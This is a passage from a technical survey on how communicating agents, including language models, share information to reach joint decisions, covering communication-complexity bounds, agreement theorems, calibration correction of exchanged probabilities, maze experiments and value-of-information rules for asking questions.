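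Finding the best trip therefore answers the disjointness question for 2,500 corridors, and takes at least 2,499 bits in the worst case. The house has 5,050 corridors, so a player who reported each one as 0 or 1 would send only about twice the minimum. In a large house with counts of 0 or 1, no method can therefore guarantee finding the exact optimum with drastically fewer bits.

For six rooms, the same argument gives a minimum of only 5 bits, and all 15 counts fit on one line of text. So message length can't explain why the best version of the agent built by Jeknić and colleagues missed the joint optimum in 55% of its games against a copy of itself.

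### Two costs that vary smoothly

Some joint decisions involve setting a quantity rather than choosing from a list. For example, two organisers might have to agree on the length of a session, when each knows only how inconvenient every possible length would be for its own side. Tsitsiklis and Luo (1987) analysed this kind of problem in *Communication Complexity of Convex Optimization*. Two processors each hold a convex function, $f_1$ and $f_2$, both defined on $[0,1]^n$. The functions may have flat parts. The processors exchange bits until the first processor can name a point where $f_1+f_2$ is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum.

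The bounds of Tsitsiklis and Luo, each up to a constant factor, are as follows.

| Functions | Bits needed, at least | Bits sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, with limited height and slope | $n\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $n^2\log(1/\varepsilon)\,(\log n+\log(1/\varepsilon))$ |
| Strongly convex | $n(\log n+\log(1/\varepsilon))$ | $n\log n\,(\log n+\log(1/\varepsilon))$ |
| One dimension ($n=1$), limited height and slope | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |

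The lower bounds come from a counting argument. Suppose $f_1$ is completely flat, so that only $f_2$ matters. The first processor must choose a point based on the bits it has received, and $T$ bits can lead it to at most $2^T$ different points. The minimum of $f_2$ may be anywhere, so every possible location must have one of these points close to it. Covering an $n$-dimensional region this finely takes on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^n$ points, so $T$ must be at least about $n\log(1/\varepsilon)$. *Towards Tight Communication Lower Bounds for Distributed Optimisation* (2020) points out that this argument restricts only what the processor that gives the answer receives, and implies nothing directly about the other processors.

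The upper bound in the first row comes from a method much like the search through price lists. Both processors calculate the centre of the region that may still contain the minimum. Each sends the other its function's value at that point and its slope in each of the $n$ directions, and both discard the part of the region that the slopes rule out. They repeat this for about $n\log(1/\varepsilon)$ stages, and each stage requires sending at least $n$ numbers.

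That leaves a gap between $n$ and $n^2$. Tsitsiklis and Luo believed that $n^2$ could not be improved, because they found it hard to imagine useful information about a function near a point that took fewer than about $n$ messages. They proved it only for protocols that send every digit in order and give the same number of digits for each direction. Basu, Kerger and Molinaro (2025), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Binary First-Order Oracles for Convex Optimization*, removed that restriction in a related setting, where an algorithm looks for a point in a convex set and can ask for single bits of the direction in which the set lies. They showed that the algorithm needs on the order of $n^2$ bits, and conjecture that the same holds for minimising a function without constraints.

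Strongly convex functions curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, and the version in the table also limits how fast their slopes can change. As the processors approach the minimum, their steps get smaller and the slopes change less. Each processor can then send a small correction to the slope it last reported instead of the full slope, which removes the $n^2$.

Arjevani and Shamir (2015), in *Communication Complexity of Distributed Convex Learning and Optimization*, studied machines that may exchange messages only once. Across a broad range of cases, unless the machines send on the order of $n^2$ bits, no method can guarantee a better result than the own-view optimum, found by minimizing one machine's own function. Arjevani and Shamir also show that the minimum number of rounds falls as the machines' functions become more alike, and that machines with identical functions don't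 need to communicate at all.

### The one-dimensional protocol step by step

If the minimum of $f_1+f_2$ lies inside the region, the two slopes cancel there, so $f_1'$ equals $-f_2'$. Tsitsiklis and Luo's protocol for one dimension searches for the position of the minimum and this common slope at the same time. Both processors track an interval $[a,b]$ for the position, initially $[0,1]$, and an interval $[c,d]$ for the slope, initially $[-1,1]$. At each stage, they compute the midpoint $m$ of the first interval and the midpoint $q$ of the second. Processor 1 sends 1 if $f_1'(m)>q$ and 0 otherwise. Processor 2 does the same with $-f_2'(m)$.

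- If they send 0 and 1, the slope of the sum at $m$ is negative, so the minimum is to the right and $a$ moves to $m$.
- If they send 1 and 0, the slope of the sum is positive and $b$ moves to $m$.
- If both send 1, the common slope must be above $q$ whichever side of $m$ the minimum is on, so $c$ moves to $q$.
- If both send 0, the common slope is at most $q$, and $d$ moves to $q$.

The third rule works because, from left to right, $f_1'$ never decreases and $-f_2'$ never increases. If the minimum is to the right of $m$, $f_1'$ is at least as high at the minimum as at $m$, so it is above $q$. If the minimum is to the left of $m$, the same is true of $-f_2'$.

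For example, let $f_1(x)=(x-0.1)^2/4$ and $f_2(x)=(x-0.7)^2/4$. Their sum is smallest at $x=0.4$, where $f_1$ has slope $0.15$ and $f_2$ has slope $-0.15$. The first six stages go like this.

| Stage | $m$ | $q$ | $f_1'(m)$ | $-f_2'(m)$ | Bits | What both learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1, 1 | slope above 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0, 0 | slope at most 0.5 |
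| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0, 0 | slope at most 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1, 0 | position at most 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0, 1 | position at least 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.1375 | 0.1625 | 1, 1 | slope above 0.125 |

After 12 bits, both agents know that the minimum lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Neither has sent the value of a slope or described its function. Every stage halves one of the two intervals, so after about $2\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ stages at least one interval is shorter than $\varepsilon$. For an accuracy of a thousandth, this takes roughly 40 bits.

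If the position interval becomes that short first, any point in it will do. If the slope interval does, Tsitsiklis and Luo take the current midpoint $m$, on the grounds that both slopes there lie within $[c,d]$. That isn't always true after $m$ has moved. With $f_1(x)=\tfrac12|x-0.6|$, $f_2(x)=0.0001x$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the protocol stops at 0.75, where the sum is 0.075 above its minimum. To fix this, processor 2 can send the two ends of the stretch on which its own slope fits $[c,d]$, rounded to about $\varepsilon$, and processor 1 can pick a point there where its slope fits too. This adds only about $2\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, so the bound in the table still holds.

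### What language models lose along the way

Communication complexity assumes that both parties choose the best possible messages and make no mistakes. Chu and Shen tested how far language models fall short of that, and at which step. They separate three requirements. *Sufficiency* means the message format can carry the information the joint prediction needs. *Selection* means the sender picks out and sends the relevant facts. *Utilisation* means the recipient draws the right conclusion from the messages it receives.

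Their example of insufficient messages is the connector order from the previous section. Suppose there are two types of connector, each equally likely in the order and in the delivery. Whichever type an agent sees, it puts the chance of a match at 50%. If the agents exchange only their probabilities, both correctly report 50% every time, and neither learns anything about what the other saw.

Chu and Shen measure what such reports lose. Let $Y$ be the yes-or-no outcome, $S$ the information that all agents share, $U$ all their private information and $P^*$ the list of exact probabilities that the agents would report. A prediction that gives probability $p$ to what actually happens costs $-\ln p$, which is zero for a certain and correct prediction and about 0.693 for a 50% guess. The lowest average cost achievable from some information $Z$ is the conditional entropy $H(Y\mid S,Z)$. The *reporting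 loss* is then

$$\Delta_P = H(Y\mid S,P^*)-H(Y\mid S,U)=I(Y;U\mid S,P^*),$$

the information about the outcome that the private facts contain and the probabilities leave out. For the connectors, the first term is $\ln 2$ and the second is 0, so the reports lose everything.

Probabilities can also be a sufficient message. In Chu and Shen's monitoring task, three agents each read a separate sensor that is right 70% of the time about whether a machine is faulty, and all three see the result of a shared inspection. Given the machine's true state, the readings are independent. The exact joint probability then follows from the three reports:

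$$\operatorname{logit}P=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\operatorname{logit}P_i-2\operatorname{logit}P_S,\qquad \operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $P_S$ is the probability based on the inspection alone. The subtraction is necessary because each agent has already taken the inspection into account, and simply adding the reports would count it three times. When the inspection was 75% reliable, leaving out the correction raised the average loss from 0.398 to 0.638.

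The main experiments used two open-weight models, the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5. In the compatibility test, one agent saw an order's requirements for connector, capacity and temperature, and the other saw a product's specifications. When the agents reported probabilities and a formula combined them, the result was right in 44 of 60 cases (73%). When a program passed on the underlying facts and a model read them, the model was right in all 60. The models had calculated their own probabilities exactly, so the whole difference came from the format. Only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible, so answering "no" every time would be right for 72% of them, almost the same rate as the formula achieved.

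Another test varied the reporting loss across nine settings, from 0 to 0.693. For the larger model, the extra loss from exchanging probabilities instead of facts always stayed within 0.020 of the calculated loss. The smaller model's own errors obscured the pattern.

### Asking first, and reading what arrives

To test selection, Chu and Shen turned the index problem into a lookup task. One agent held a manual with 16 or 64 error codes and a yes-or-no decision for each. Another knew which code had come up. The final reader, another copy of the model, could receive messages totaling at most 64 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. When a program that didn't know the code sent as many entries as would fit, the reader got 74 of 100 answers right. When the agent with the code spoke first, both models got all 100 right.

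In the one-shot version, seven entries fitted into the budget, and the right one was among them in 29 cases. In the rest, the reader had to guess, helped somewhat by knowing that exactly half of the entries were "yes". When the models themselves chose what to send without knowing the code, they sent fewer entries than the budget allowed and did worse, with 66 and 69 correct answers. When everyone knew the code from the start, both methods scored 100, so asking made no difference.

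The advantage of asking depended on a wasteful format. Each entry was sent as a labelled fact such as "E017=1", so a full 64-entry manual took 460 tokens. Chu and Shen then had a program write the same table in hexadecimal, which packs four yes-or-no entries into one character. The table and the code together took at most 33 tokens, and a single message did as well as asking first, with all 50 sampled cases correct. The theoretical minimum for an unknown entry was still 64 bits for 64 entries, but one token can carry many bits, so a compact message fits easily into 64 tokens.

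With 1,024 entries, the hexadecimal table still fitted within a limit of 256 tokens. The larger model received the whole table and the code but still gave the wrong answer in 3 of 25 cases. Its reasoning was limited to 4,096 tokens. When Chu and Shen raised that limit to 32,768 and repeated the same prompts, it got all 25 right. Asking first had also scored 25 out of 25, with far shorter messages, but it needed three calls to the model instead of one and about eight times as much processing in total. Communication complexity would count only the messages, not the processing.

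Other failures occurred because the models left out necessary information. In the compatibility test, when the agents took turns choosing facts within the 64-token budget, the two Qwen models got 50 and 53 of the 60 cases right. The first speaker often left out the temperature requirement. Its three relevant facts would have taken 19 of the 21 tokens it was allowed, but it was advised to send at most two facts. In the lookup task, a smaller model from another family, Google's Gemma 4 E4B, failed to pass on the code in 32 of 50 exchanges. It got 35 answers right when it was supposed to ask first and 37 without asking. The reader answered correctly in all 16 cases where it received both the code and the right entry.

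Because Chu and Shen invented the tasks, they could calculate the best possible prediction for each case and tell whether an error came from the message or from how the recipient used it. The limits on sufficiency apply to any agent, so even a much stronger model could not get more out of two reports of 50%. The errors in selection and utilisation do depend on the model, and the error rates are a poor guide to what leading models would do. The three models are small by late-2026 standards, and the misreading of the table was measured on 25 cases and disappeared with more reasoning. The design also rules out some mistakes that are possible in free conversation. In the tests with labelled facts, a program copied the facts that the agents selected, so an agent could omit a fact but could not get it wrong. The travellers type their coin counts into the chat themselves, so they could misstate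 them.

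## Sending proposals, probabilities or full reasoning

On the four-room board, two players who only name their favourite trips will never mention the joint optimum, L-B-K-A. Each player counts 2 fewer coins on that trip than on its own favourite, so neither has a reason to suggest it, and repeating their favourites doesn't change that.

A proposal alone doesn't show how strongly the agent prefers it. Shi and colleagues asked whether agents do better if they send a probability for each possible action instead of naming one. Their smallest example has two hidden digits, each 0 or 1. Alice sees the first digit and Bob sees the second. For example, the state 00 could have probability 0.22, and 01, 10 and 11 could have probability 0.26 each. Action A is correct in every state except 00, where action B is correct.

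If Alice sees a 1, she is certain of A. If she sees a 0, she gives A a probability of 0.26/0.48, or about 54%. She names A either way, and so does Bob, so neither learns the other's digit. They always choose A and are right 78% of the time. If Alice instead sends her probability, 100% or 54%, Bob can tell which digit she saw, and they are always right.

### The chained-parity task

Shi and colleagues extended this idea to a task in which the agents need several rounds. There are several hidden bits, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and independent of the rest. Alice sees the odd-numbered bits and Bob sees the even-numbered ones. With three bits and the weights 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, action 1 is correct with probability

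$$p^*=0.5+0.20\,b_1+0.15\,b_1b_2+0.10\,b_1b_2b_3,$$

and otherwise action 0 is correct. Both agents know the formula. Each product records a parity, that is, whether the number of $-1$s so far is even or odd. A later bit is useless to an agent that doesn't know the earlier ones, which is why the parities form a chain.

Suppose the bits are $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$. Then $p^*=0.5+0.20-0.15-0.10=0.45$, and an agent that saw all three would choose action 0. If Alice and Bob exchange probabilities, they get there in three messages:

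1. Alice knows $b_1$ and $b_3$. The last two terms both contain $b_2$, which she can't see, so for her they average zero. She sends 0.70.
2. Bob knows that Alice would have sent 0.30 if $b_1$ had been $-1$, so $b_1$ must be $+1$. He adds the term with his own bit, while the last term averages zero for him because he can't see $b_3$. He sends 0.55.
3. Alice knows that Bob would have sent 0.85 if $b_2$ had been $+1$, so $b_2$ must be $-1$. She now has all three bits, reaches 0.45 and chooses action 0.

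Now suppose Alice and Bob each send only the action they currently think is more likely to be correct. Alice gives action 1 a 0.70 probability of being correct, so she sends "1", and Bob learns $b_1$ from her message. His probability becomes 0.55, so he also sends "1". If $b_2$ had been different, his probability would have been 0.85 and he would still have sent "1", so Alice learns nothing about $b_2$. Her probability stays at 0.70, and every later message is also "1".

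The pair that exchanges actions therefore always follows $b_1$. This differs from the best choice with full information when $b_2=-1$ and $b_3=+1$, which happens a quarter of the time. The pair loses little accuracy because these are the closest cases, where the better action is correct 55% of the time and the other 45%. Overall, following $b_1$ is right 70% of the time, compared with 72.5% with full information.

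For a chain of any length with weights $\alpha_1,\alpha_2,\ldots$, Shi and colleagues prove that the actions stall in this way whenever $\alpha_1>\alpha_2$. They also prove that the probability sent in round $k$ takes in exactly one new parity, provided that different earlier bits always lead to different numbers. The average squared error, beyond what even a fully informed agent would make, is then

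$$\sum_{j>k}\alpha_j^2,$$

which in the example is 0.0325 after one message, 0.01 after two and zero after three. Small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, behaved much as the theory predicts when the researchers trained them on a 30-bit version. Over five rounds, the networks that exchanged probabilities followed the theoretical curve, and those that exchanged actions stalled.

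Sending actions fails here because the protocol makes Bob send his current best action, which is the same for both values of $b_2$. The shortness of the message isn't the problem, since Bob could give Alice everything she needs by sending $b_2$ itself in a single bit. When the agents send probabilities, the number must be able to take $2^k$ different values after $k$ rounds, so they have to state it to more and more decimal places as the conversation goes on.

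### What agreement proves

When Alice and Bob exchange actions, they agree from the first round on, but sometimes they are both wrong. Economists have long studied what agreement proves. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann considered two agents who start from the same probabilities for everything (a common prior), learn different facts, and update correctly by Bayes' rule. He proved that their current estimates must be equal if they are *common knowledge*, meaning that both agents know the estimates, both know that both know them, and so on. This holds even if neither agent has any idea what the other has seen. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) shows that large disagreements remain impossible when the common knowledge is only approximate.

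The agents can reach this point by taking turns to announce their estimates and updating on what they hear. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that, to bring their estimates within $\varepsilon$ of each other with probability at least $1-\delta$, they need on the order of $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages of two bits each, however much each of them knows. This is consistent with the much larger lower bounds of communication complexity, because those count the bits needed to get the right answer, and agents who only have to agree with each other can stop sooner.

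*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives the standard example of agreement without accuracy, which has the same form as Chu and Shen's connector order. Alice and Bob each hold a random bit and want to know whether the two bits differ. Both say 50%, so they agree at once, although their bits together determine the answer. The chained-parity task would fail in the same way without its first term. Alice and Bob would both report 0.5 whatever their bits were, so neither would learn anything from the other's report. The 0.20 term makes $b_1$ informative by itself, so Alice's first report depends on it.

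Two pieces of information are *complements* if each is worth more to someone who already has the other, and *substitutes* if each is worth less. Frongillo and colleagues measure the worth of information by how much it reduces the average squared error. The two random bits are complements, because learning Alice's bit reduces the error by ¼ for someone who knows Bob's and by nothing for someone who doesn't. If both agents have seen the same fact, their information is substitutes, because hearing the fact again is worth nothing. The paper proves that if the agents' pieces of information are substitutes, and remain so after anything the agents might say to each other, then agents who nearly agree are also close to the estimate they would have made with all their information pooled.

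### Calibration in place of perfect reasoning

These theorems assume that agents share a correct prior and update it without error, which no existing systems do. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces that assumption with a condition that a program can meet.

The condition builds on ordinary calibration. An agent is *calibrated* if, among all the cases in which it gives an action a probability of 70%, that action is correct 70% of the time. Let $a^*$ be the correct action and $\hat p_k$ the list of probabilities sent in round $k$. Calibration requires

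$$\Pr(a^*=a\mid \hat p_k)=\hat p_k(a)\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

*Conversation calibration* requires the same within each group of cases in which the partner's last message was the same:

$$\Pr(a^*=a\mid \hat p_k,\hat p_{k-1})=\hat p_k(a).$$

Suppose Bob says 70% in 1,000 conversations and the action is correct in 700 of them. He is calibrated at 70%. But suppose Alice had just said 90% in 500 of these conversations, where the action was correct 450 times, and 50% in the other 500, where it was correct 250 times. Then Bob isn't conversation-calibrated, because he could have improved his forecast by using hers. Neither condition makes an agent well informed. For example, in a task where action 1 is correct half the time, an agent that always says 50% is perfectly calibrated.

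Collina and colleagues proved that two conversation-calibrated agents agree about as fast as Aaronson's perfect reasoners. Over a long series of cases, they come within $\varepsilon$ of each other after at most $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ rounds in all but a fraction $\delta$ of the cases. If they exchange only recommended actions and satisfy a corresponding condition, the limit falls to $1/(\varepsilon\delta)$ rounds, and agreement means that each considers the other's action to be within $\varepsilon$ of the best. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1, the limits are 1,000 and 100 rounds. These limits are worst-case guarantees, and most experiments with language models stop after a handful of turns.

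Agreement on actions takes less communication, but the chained-parity task shows that agents can agree and still be inaccurate. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, therefore asked when agreement also brings accuracy. Their condition is that whenever some rule using both agents' information predicts better than a constant guess, some rule using only one agent's information must also do so, if only slightly. Linear rules, which add up weighted pieces of information, satisfy this condition. It follows that when perfect Bayesians agree, their prediction is always at least as accurate as the best linear rule applied to everything the two know. This guarantee holds for any problem, but it doesn't help with the two random bits, where the best linear rule is to say 50% every time.

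Agents that exchange only their first estimates can fall short even on problems where the guarantee is nontrivial. Collina and colleagues describe a case in which the best predictions from Alice's information, from Bob's and from both together are all linear, but nobody could recover the best joint prediction from the two separate ones, so the agents have to respond to each other.

### Distorted reports and how to correct them

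Language models often state poorly calibrated probabilities. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that one model, debating a set of hard maths problems with copies of itself, averaged 98.1% confidence but was right 14.4% of the time. Discussion can worsen calibration. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents' confidence rose by 5.54 points in discussions that ended in a correct answer and by 10.49 points in those that ended in a wrong one. The errors also vary by model. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT models exaggerated in both directions, while a Llama model shifted everything downwards. It also found that when agents yield easily to one another, one-sided distortions can build into a confidently wrong consensus.

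Shi and colleagues describe two such distortions with one formula. If $p_k$ is what the speaker should report and $p_{k-1}$ is the partner's last message, the speaker instead sends

$$\hat p_k=\tfrac12+c\,\bigl(p_k-\tfrac12\bigr)+\lambda\,\bigl(p_{k-1}-\tfrac12\bigr).$$

A value of $c$ above 1 makes the speaker overconfident. A positive $\lambda$ makes the speaker lean towards what its partner has just said, regardless of its own evidence.

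Overconfidence or leaning towards Alice can each make her misread Bob's bit if the second weight in the chained-parity example is 0.05 instead of 0.15. Suppose Alice has correctly sent 0.70. Bob should then answer 0.75 if $b_2=+1$ and 0.65 if $b_2=-1$. When $b_2=-1$, an overconfident Bob with $c=1.6$ and no leaning sends $0.5+1.6\times0.15=0.74$. If he instead leans towards Alice with $\lambda=0.3$ and no overconfidence, he sends $0.65+0.3\times0.20=0.71$. Both reports are closer to 0.75 than to 0.65, so in either case Alice wrongly infers that $b_2=+1$. Weak new evidence is the most easily lost in this way, and neither distortion would have misled her with the original weight of 0.15.

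But Bob's error is regular, so a program can undo it. If the program has a record of many past conversations and their correct actions, it can look up how often action 1 was correct when Alice had sent 0.70 and the overconfident Bob had sent 0.74. Action 1 was correct 65% of the time, so Bob should have sent 0.65. The program needs Alice's number as well as Bob's because the effect of Bob's leaning depends on what he was leaning towards. The correction also requires Bob's different beliefs to produce different reports. If he sent 0.74 whatever his bit was, no correction could recover the bit.

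The correction algorithm applies this idea one round at a time, using a set of training problems with known answers:

1. The speaker in round $k$ produces a raw forecast for every training problem from its own view and the partner's last corrected forecast.
2. A small program, the corrector, takes in only the raw forecast and the partner's last corrected forecast and puts out new probabilities. The researchers fit it to the known answers with a penalty that is lowest, on average, when the probabilities are the true ones.
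3. The corrected forecast becomes the message for that round, and the process repeats with the other agent as speaker.

Each round has its own corrector, which then works on new problems without their answers. The agents themselves don't change. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train the agents to state calibrated confidence and to use their partners' stated confidence.

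### The maze experiments

Shi and colleagues then adapted a task from an earlier benchmark that is closer to what agents might really do. Two agents must cross a maze of 6 by 6 cells from the top left corner to the bottom right. About 30% of the cells are walls, and there is only one correct path. Each agent sees a random half of the cells, and together they see the whole maze. Before every step the agents talk for four rounds, and the last speaker's choice becomes the move. One wrong move ends the attempt. The path takes at least 10 moves, so if errors were independent, a pair that got each move right 90% of the time would finish at most about a third of the mazes.

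The researchers first trained small transformers on the task, with a new network for every round. Success rose steadily over the four rounds when the networks exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged moves. At one step where the correct move was down, the first network gave right 49% and down 39%. Its proposed move would have been wrong, but its probabilities showed how uncertain the choice was. Its partner then gave down 89%, and the probability of down reached 99% by the fourth round. When the researchers distorted the reports with overconfidence and leaning, success collapsed. Correcting each report by itself recovered much of the loss from overconfidence. When both distortions were present, a corrector that also used the partner's last report recovered nearly all of the loss.

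The second set of experiments used four OpenAI language models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Each model played with a copy of itself 10 times on each of 30 mazes. Exchanging stated probabilities instead of moves helped GPT-4.1-mini only slightly, and the other three models did about as well or worse. The researchers then fitted correctors for the probabilities on 100 other mazes. After four rounds, every model's success rate was at least twice as high with corrected probabilities as with raw ones, and the calibration error was lower.

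Part of this gain came from the layout of the mazes rather than the partner's uncertainty. Because of where the mazes start and end, the correct move is down or right 97% of the time, and the corrector could learn that from its training mazes. Shi and colleagues tested this with a crude rule that replaced a model's forecast with 50% down and 50% right whenever its top choice was up or left. For GPT-5.4-nano, this rule did about as well as the full corrector. For GPT-5, the corrector did slightly better after several rounds, so it had learned something beyond this pattern. A fairer comparison between exchanging moves and exchanging probabilities would apply the same rule to the pairs that exchange moves.

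The researchers also estimated probabilities without asking for them, by running each model 10 times on the same prompt and sending the share of runs that chose each move. For GPT-4.1-mini, this worked about as well as the corrector but cost roughly ten times as much. For GPT-5.4-nano, it was no better than the probabilities the model stated, because its 10 answers tended to agree even when they were wrong.

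### Sending more than a number

In the last maze experiment, each agent received its partner's whole response. Only GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano were tested this way, and both had success rates close to zero in every round. OpenAI's interface hides GPT-5.4-nano's reasoning, so the researchers changed that model's prompt to ask first for a free-form message to its partner. The partner read this message instead of the full reasoning. The prompts also told the models to hurry, which may not have encouraged careful messages.

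An agent sees only 18 cells and could have sent its whole map in a single message. GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the complete map, so the full information was useful. The models therefore either failed to send what mattered or failed to use what they received.

On a different task, free text did far better than numbers. Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, had four agents estimate how many workers a site would need in each of three roles. All four knew the usual workload, and each also knew one private fact about the coming week. Suppose the usual number is 10 and each fact adds 2. Every agent starts at 12, so they agree at once, but the right answer is 18. Since they all know the usual number, an agent could work out from the others' estimates that each of them had a reason to add 2, but the models rarely did. Across six models from the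 GPT and Claude families, groups that shared only their numbers ended up both accurate and in agreement in 8 of 240 runs, compared with 220 when they added explanations.

In Gao's harder task, six agents held facts that partly repeated or cancelled one another. The agents reached accurate agreement in 92 of 240 runs when they sent explanations, but in only one run when they sent numbers alone. In another 37 runs with numbers alone, they agreed on a wrong answer.

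These groups were larger than a pair, and their numbers were estimates rather than probabilities, so the study doesn't test Shi and colleagues' protocol directly. Differences between the tasks could also explain much of the contrast. Each agent in Gao's first task had a single private fact, which an ordinary explanation would usually include. In the maze, the private information is a pattern of 18 cells, and a model can write at length about which way to go without passing that pattern on.

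In *What Should Agents Say?*, Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026) compared several kinds of text message. Two agents had to answer a question from ten paragraphs, two of which were relevant, and each agent saw five. Sending the full output, including the reasoning, used many tokens and rarely gave the best answers. Sending only the conclusion did much worse, because the partner also needed the evidence and had to know what was still missing. They then designed a short record with three parts: what the sender has done or wants done next, the evidence for it, and the result. With Qwen3-32B, the largest of their three models, agents using this format scored 61.5 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer on one set of questions and used about 4,800 tokens per question. A system that kept every free-form message in the shared history scored 50.1 and used about 8,900.

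Cutting messages down to the work product, such as a retrieved fact, also often gave accurate answers, but it used about three times as many tokens as the other formats. The shortened messages lacked the remarks agents usually use to signal that they are finished, so the conversations took more turns.

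## When to tell, when to ask and when to stop

At each turn, an agent can volunteer a fact, ask for one, propose a solution or stop. Every message uses time, tokens or one of a limited number of turns, and it helps the pair only if it might change their final decision.

Decision theorists worked out in the 1960s how to weigh these costs and benefits. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply their method to language models that can question a user before acting. Let $b$ be the agent's beliefs about the unknown facts $\theta$, and let $U(\theta,a)$ be the reward for action $a$. If the agent acts at once, the best it can expect is

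$$V(b)=\max_a\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b}\,[U(\theta,a)].$$

If it first asks question $q$, it receives answer $y$ with probability $p(y\mid q,b)$, updates its beliefs to $b_y$ and then acts. The value of the question is the expected improvement:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q)=\sum_y p(y\mid q,b)\,V(b_y)-V(b).$$

The agent asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds its cost. Otherwise, it stops asking and acts.

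### A question on the four-room board

Suppose player 1 has heard all six of player 2's coin counts from the four-room board except those for L–B and K–A. Player 1 thinks each missing count is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9, and player 2 will accept any trip player 1 proposes.

The trip L-K-B-A uses neither corridor and is worth 28 coins to the pair. L-B-K-A uses both and is worth 21 coins plus the two missing counts. The missing counts average 4.5 each, so L-B-K-A is worth 30 coins on average. The third trip also uses both corridors and is always worth 8 coins less than L-B-K-A. If player 1 doesn't ask anything, it should therefore propose L-B-K-A.

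Now suppose player 1 can ask about L–B. An answer of 3 or more would not change the decision. After an answer of 0, 1 or 2, L-B-K-A would be worth 25.5, 26.5 or 27.5 on average, so player 1 would switch to the 28-coin trip and gain 2.5, 1.5 or 0.5 coins. Each answer has probability 1/10, so the question is worth 0.45 coins. If a question and its answer together cost the equivalent of 0.3 coins, player 1 should ask.

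Player 2 answers 8. L-B-K-A is now worth at least 29, and no count for K–A could change the decision, so player 1 should propose L-B-K-A without asking anything else. If the answer had been 3, a second question would have been worth one coin, because player 1 would have switched after learning that the count for K–A was between 0 and 3.

The rule counts only the value of the next question, so an agent can stop too early. If each question cost 0.5 coins, the agent would not ask the first, which is worth only 0.45 by itself. But after an answer from 1 to 4, a second question would be worth more than 0.5, and the chance to ask it raises the value of the first to 0.57. The error is larger when two missing facts are complements, like the two random bits, because neither question has any value by itself and so the agent asks neither.

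Dong and colleagues also use one-step lookahead, with a language model estimating all the probabilities. Under their rule, the value of a question depends on the stakes. In one of their games, a correct guess at an animal earns 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earns 10. A question that raises the chance of success from 60% to 70% is therefore worth 0.1 points when guessing the animal and 1 point when making the diagnosis. An agent that asks whenever its confidence is below a fixed threshold would treat the two cases alike. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

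These agents questioned a user rather than a partner who was also deciding what to say. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses the same comparison for an assistant, but with a length penalty that is zero up to a word budget and then rises steadily.

### Telling is harder to value than asking

An agent that asks a question knows what information it lacks, but when it volunteers a fact, it may not know whether its partner already has that fact or what difference it would make. The training scheme of Chen and colleagues avoids this difficulty because the program that scores the messages has access to every agent's information and the best option.

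For each listener, the program calculates the probability that a perfect reasoner with that listener's information would assign to the best option. A stated fact earns one bit for each listener for whom it raises that probability from ¼ to ½. Repeating a known fact earns nothing, and the program deducts a small amount for every stated rating. It scores a request as soon as the agent makes it, based on what a truthful answer would add, whether or not anyone replies.

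After training, agents asked for clarification more reliably but were no better at judging when to stop. Across three small models and three unfamiliar tasks, the share of conversations in which agents went ahead without a clarification they needed fell from 36.4% to 32.0%. The share in which they didn't recognise when to stop rose from 18.5% to 22.4%, and premature endings rose from 6.8% to 8.8%. The training scheme rewards agents for telling, asking and using what they hear, but not for ending a discussion at the right time.

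### Free, costly and absent communication

Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, extended the Dec-POMDP with messages that may reduce the team's reward, and studied how this affects the whole team plan. They assumed that agents receive every message instantly and understand it correctly.

If agents can send messages without penalty, no policy can beat telling teammates everything. Agents who have shared all their observations can work out what messages any quieter team would have sent and act as that team would have acted, so they can always do at least as well.

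Free communication can also make the best plan much easier to find. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a team can reach a given expected reward within a fixed number of steps.

| What the agents observe | No messages | Messages at any cost | Free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the full state | P | P | P |
| Their observations together reveal the state | NEXP | NEXP | P |
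| Even together, their observations leave doubt | NEXP | NEXP | PSPACE |
| Nobody observes anything | NP | NP | NP |

Each entry means the problem is among the hardest in that class. Computers can solve problems in P in polynomial time, and problems in PSPACE with a polynomial amount of memory. For the NEXP entries, even writing down a plan may take exponential time, and no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

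Planning is easier when messages carry no penalty, because the agents can share everything they observe and plan as if they were one agent. When messages do carry a penalty, the planner has to decide what each agent should say after every possible series of observations, when neither agent knows what the other has seen. In the worst case this is as hard as planning without messages, because if the penalty is large enough, the best plan is to send none.

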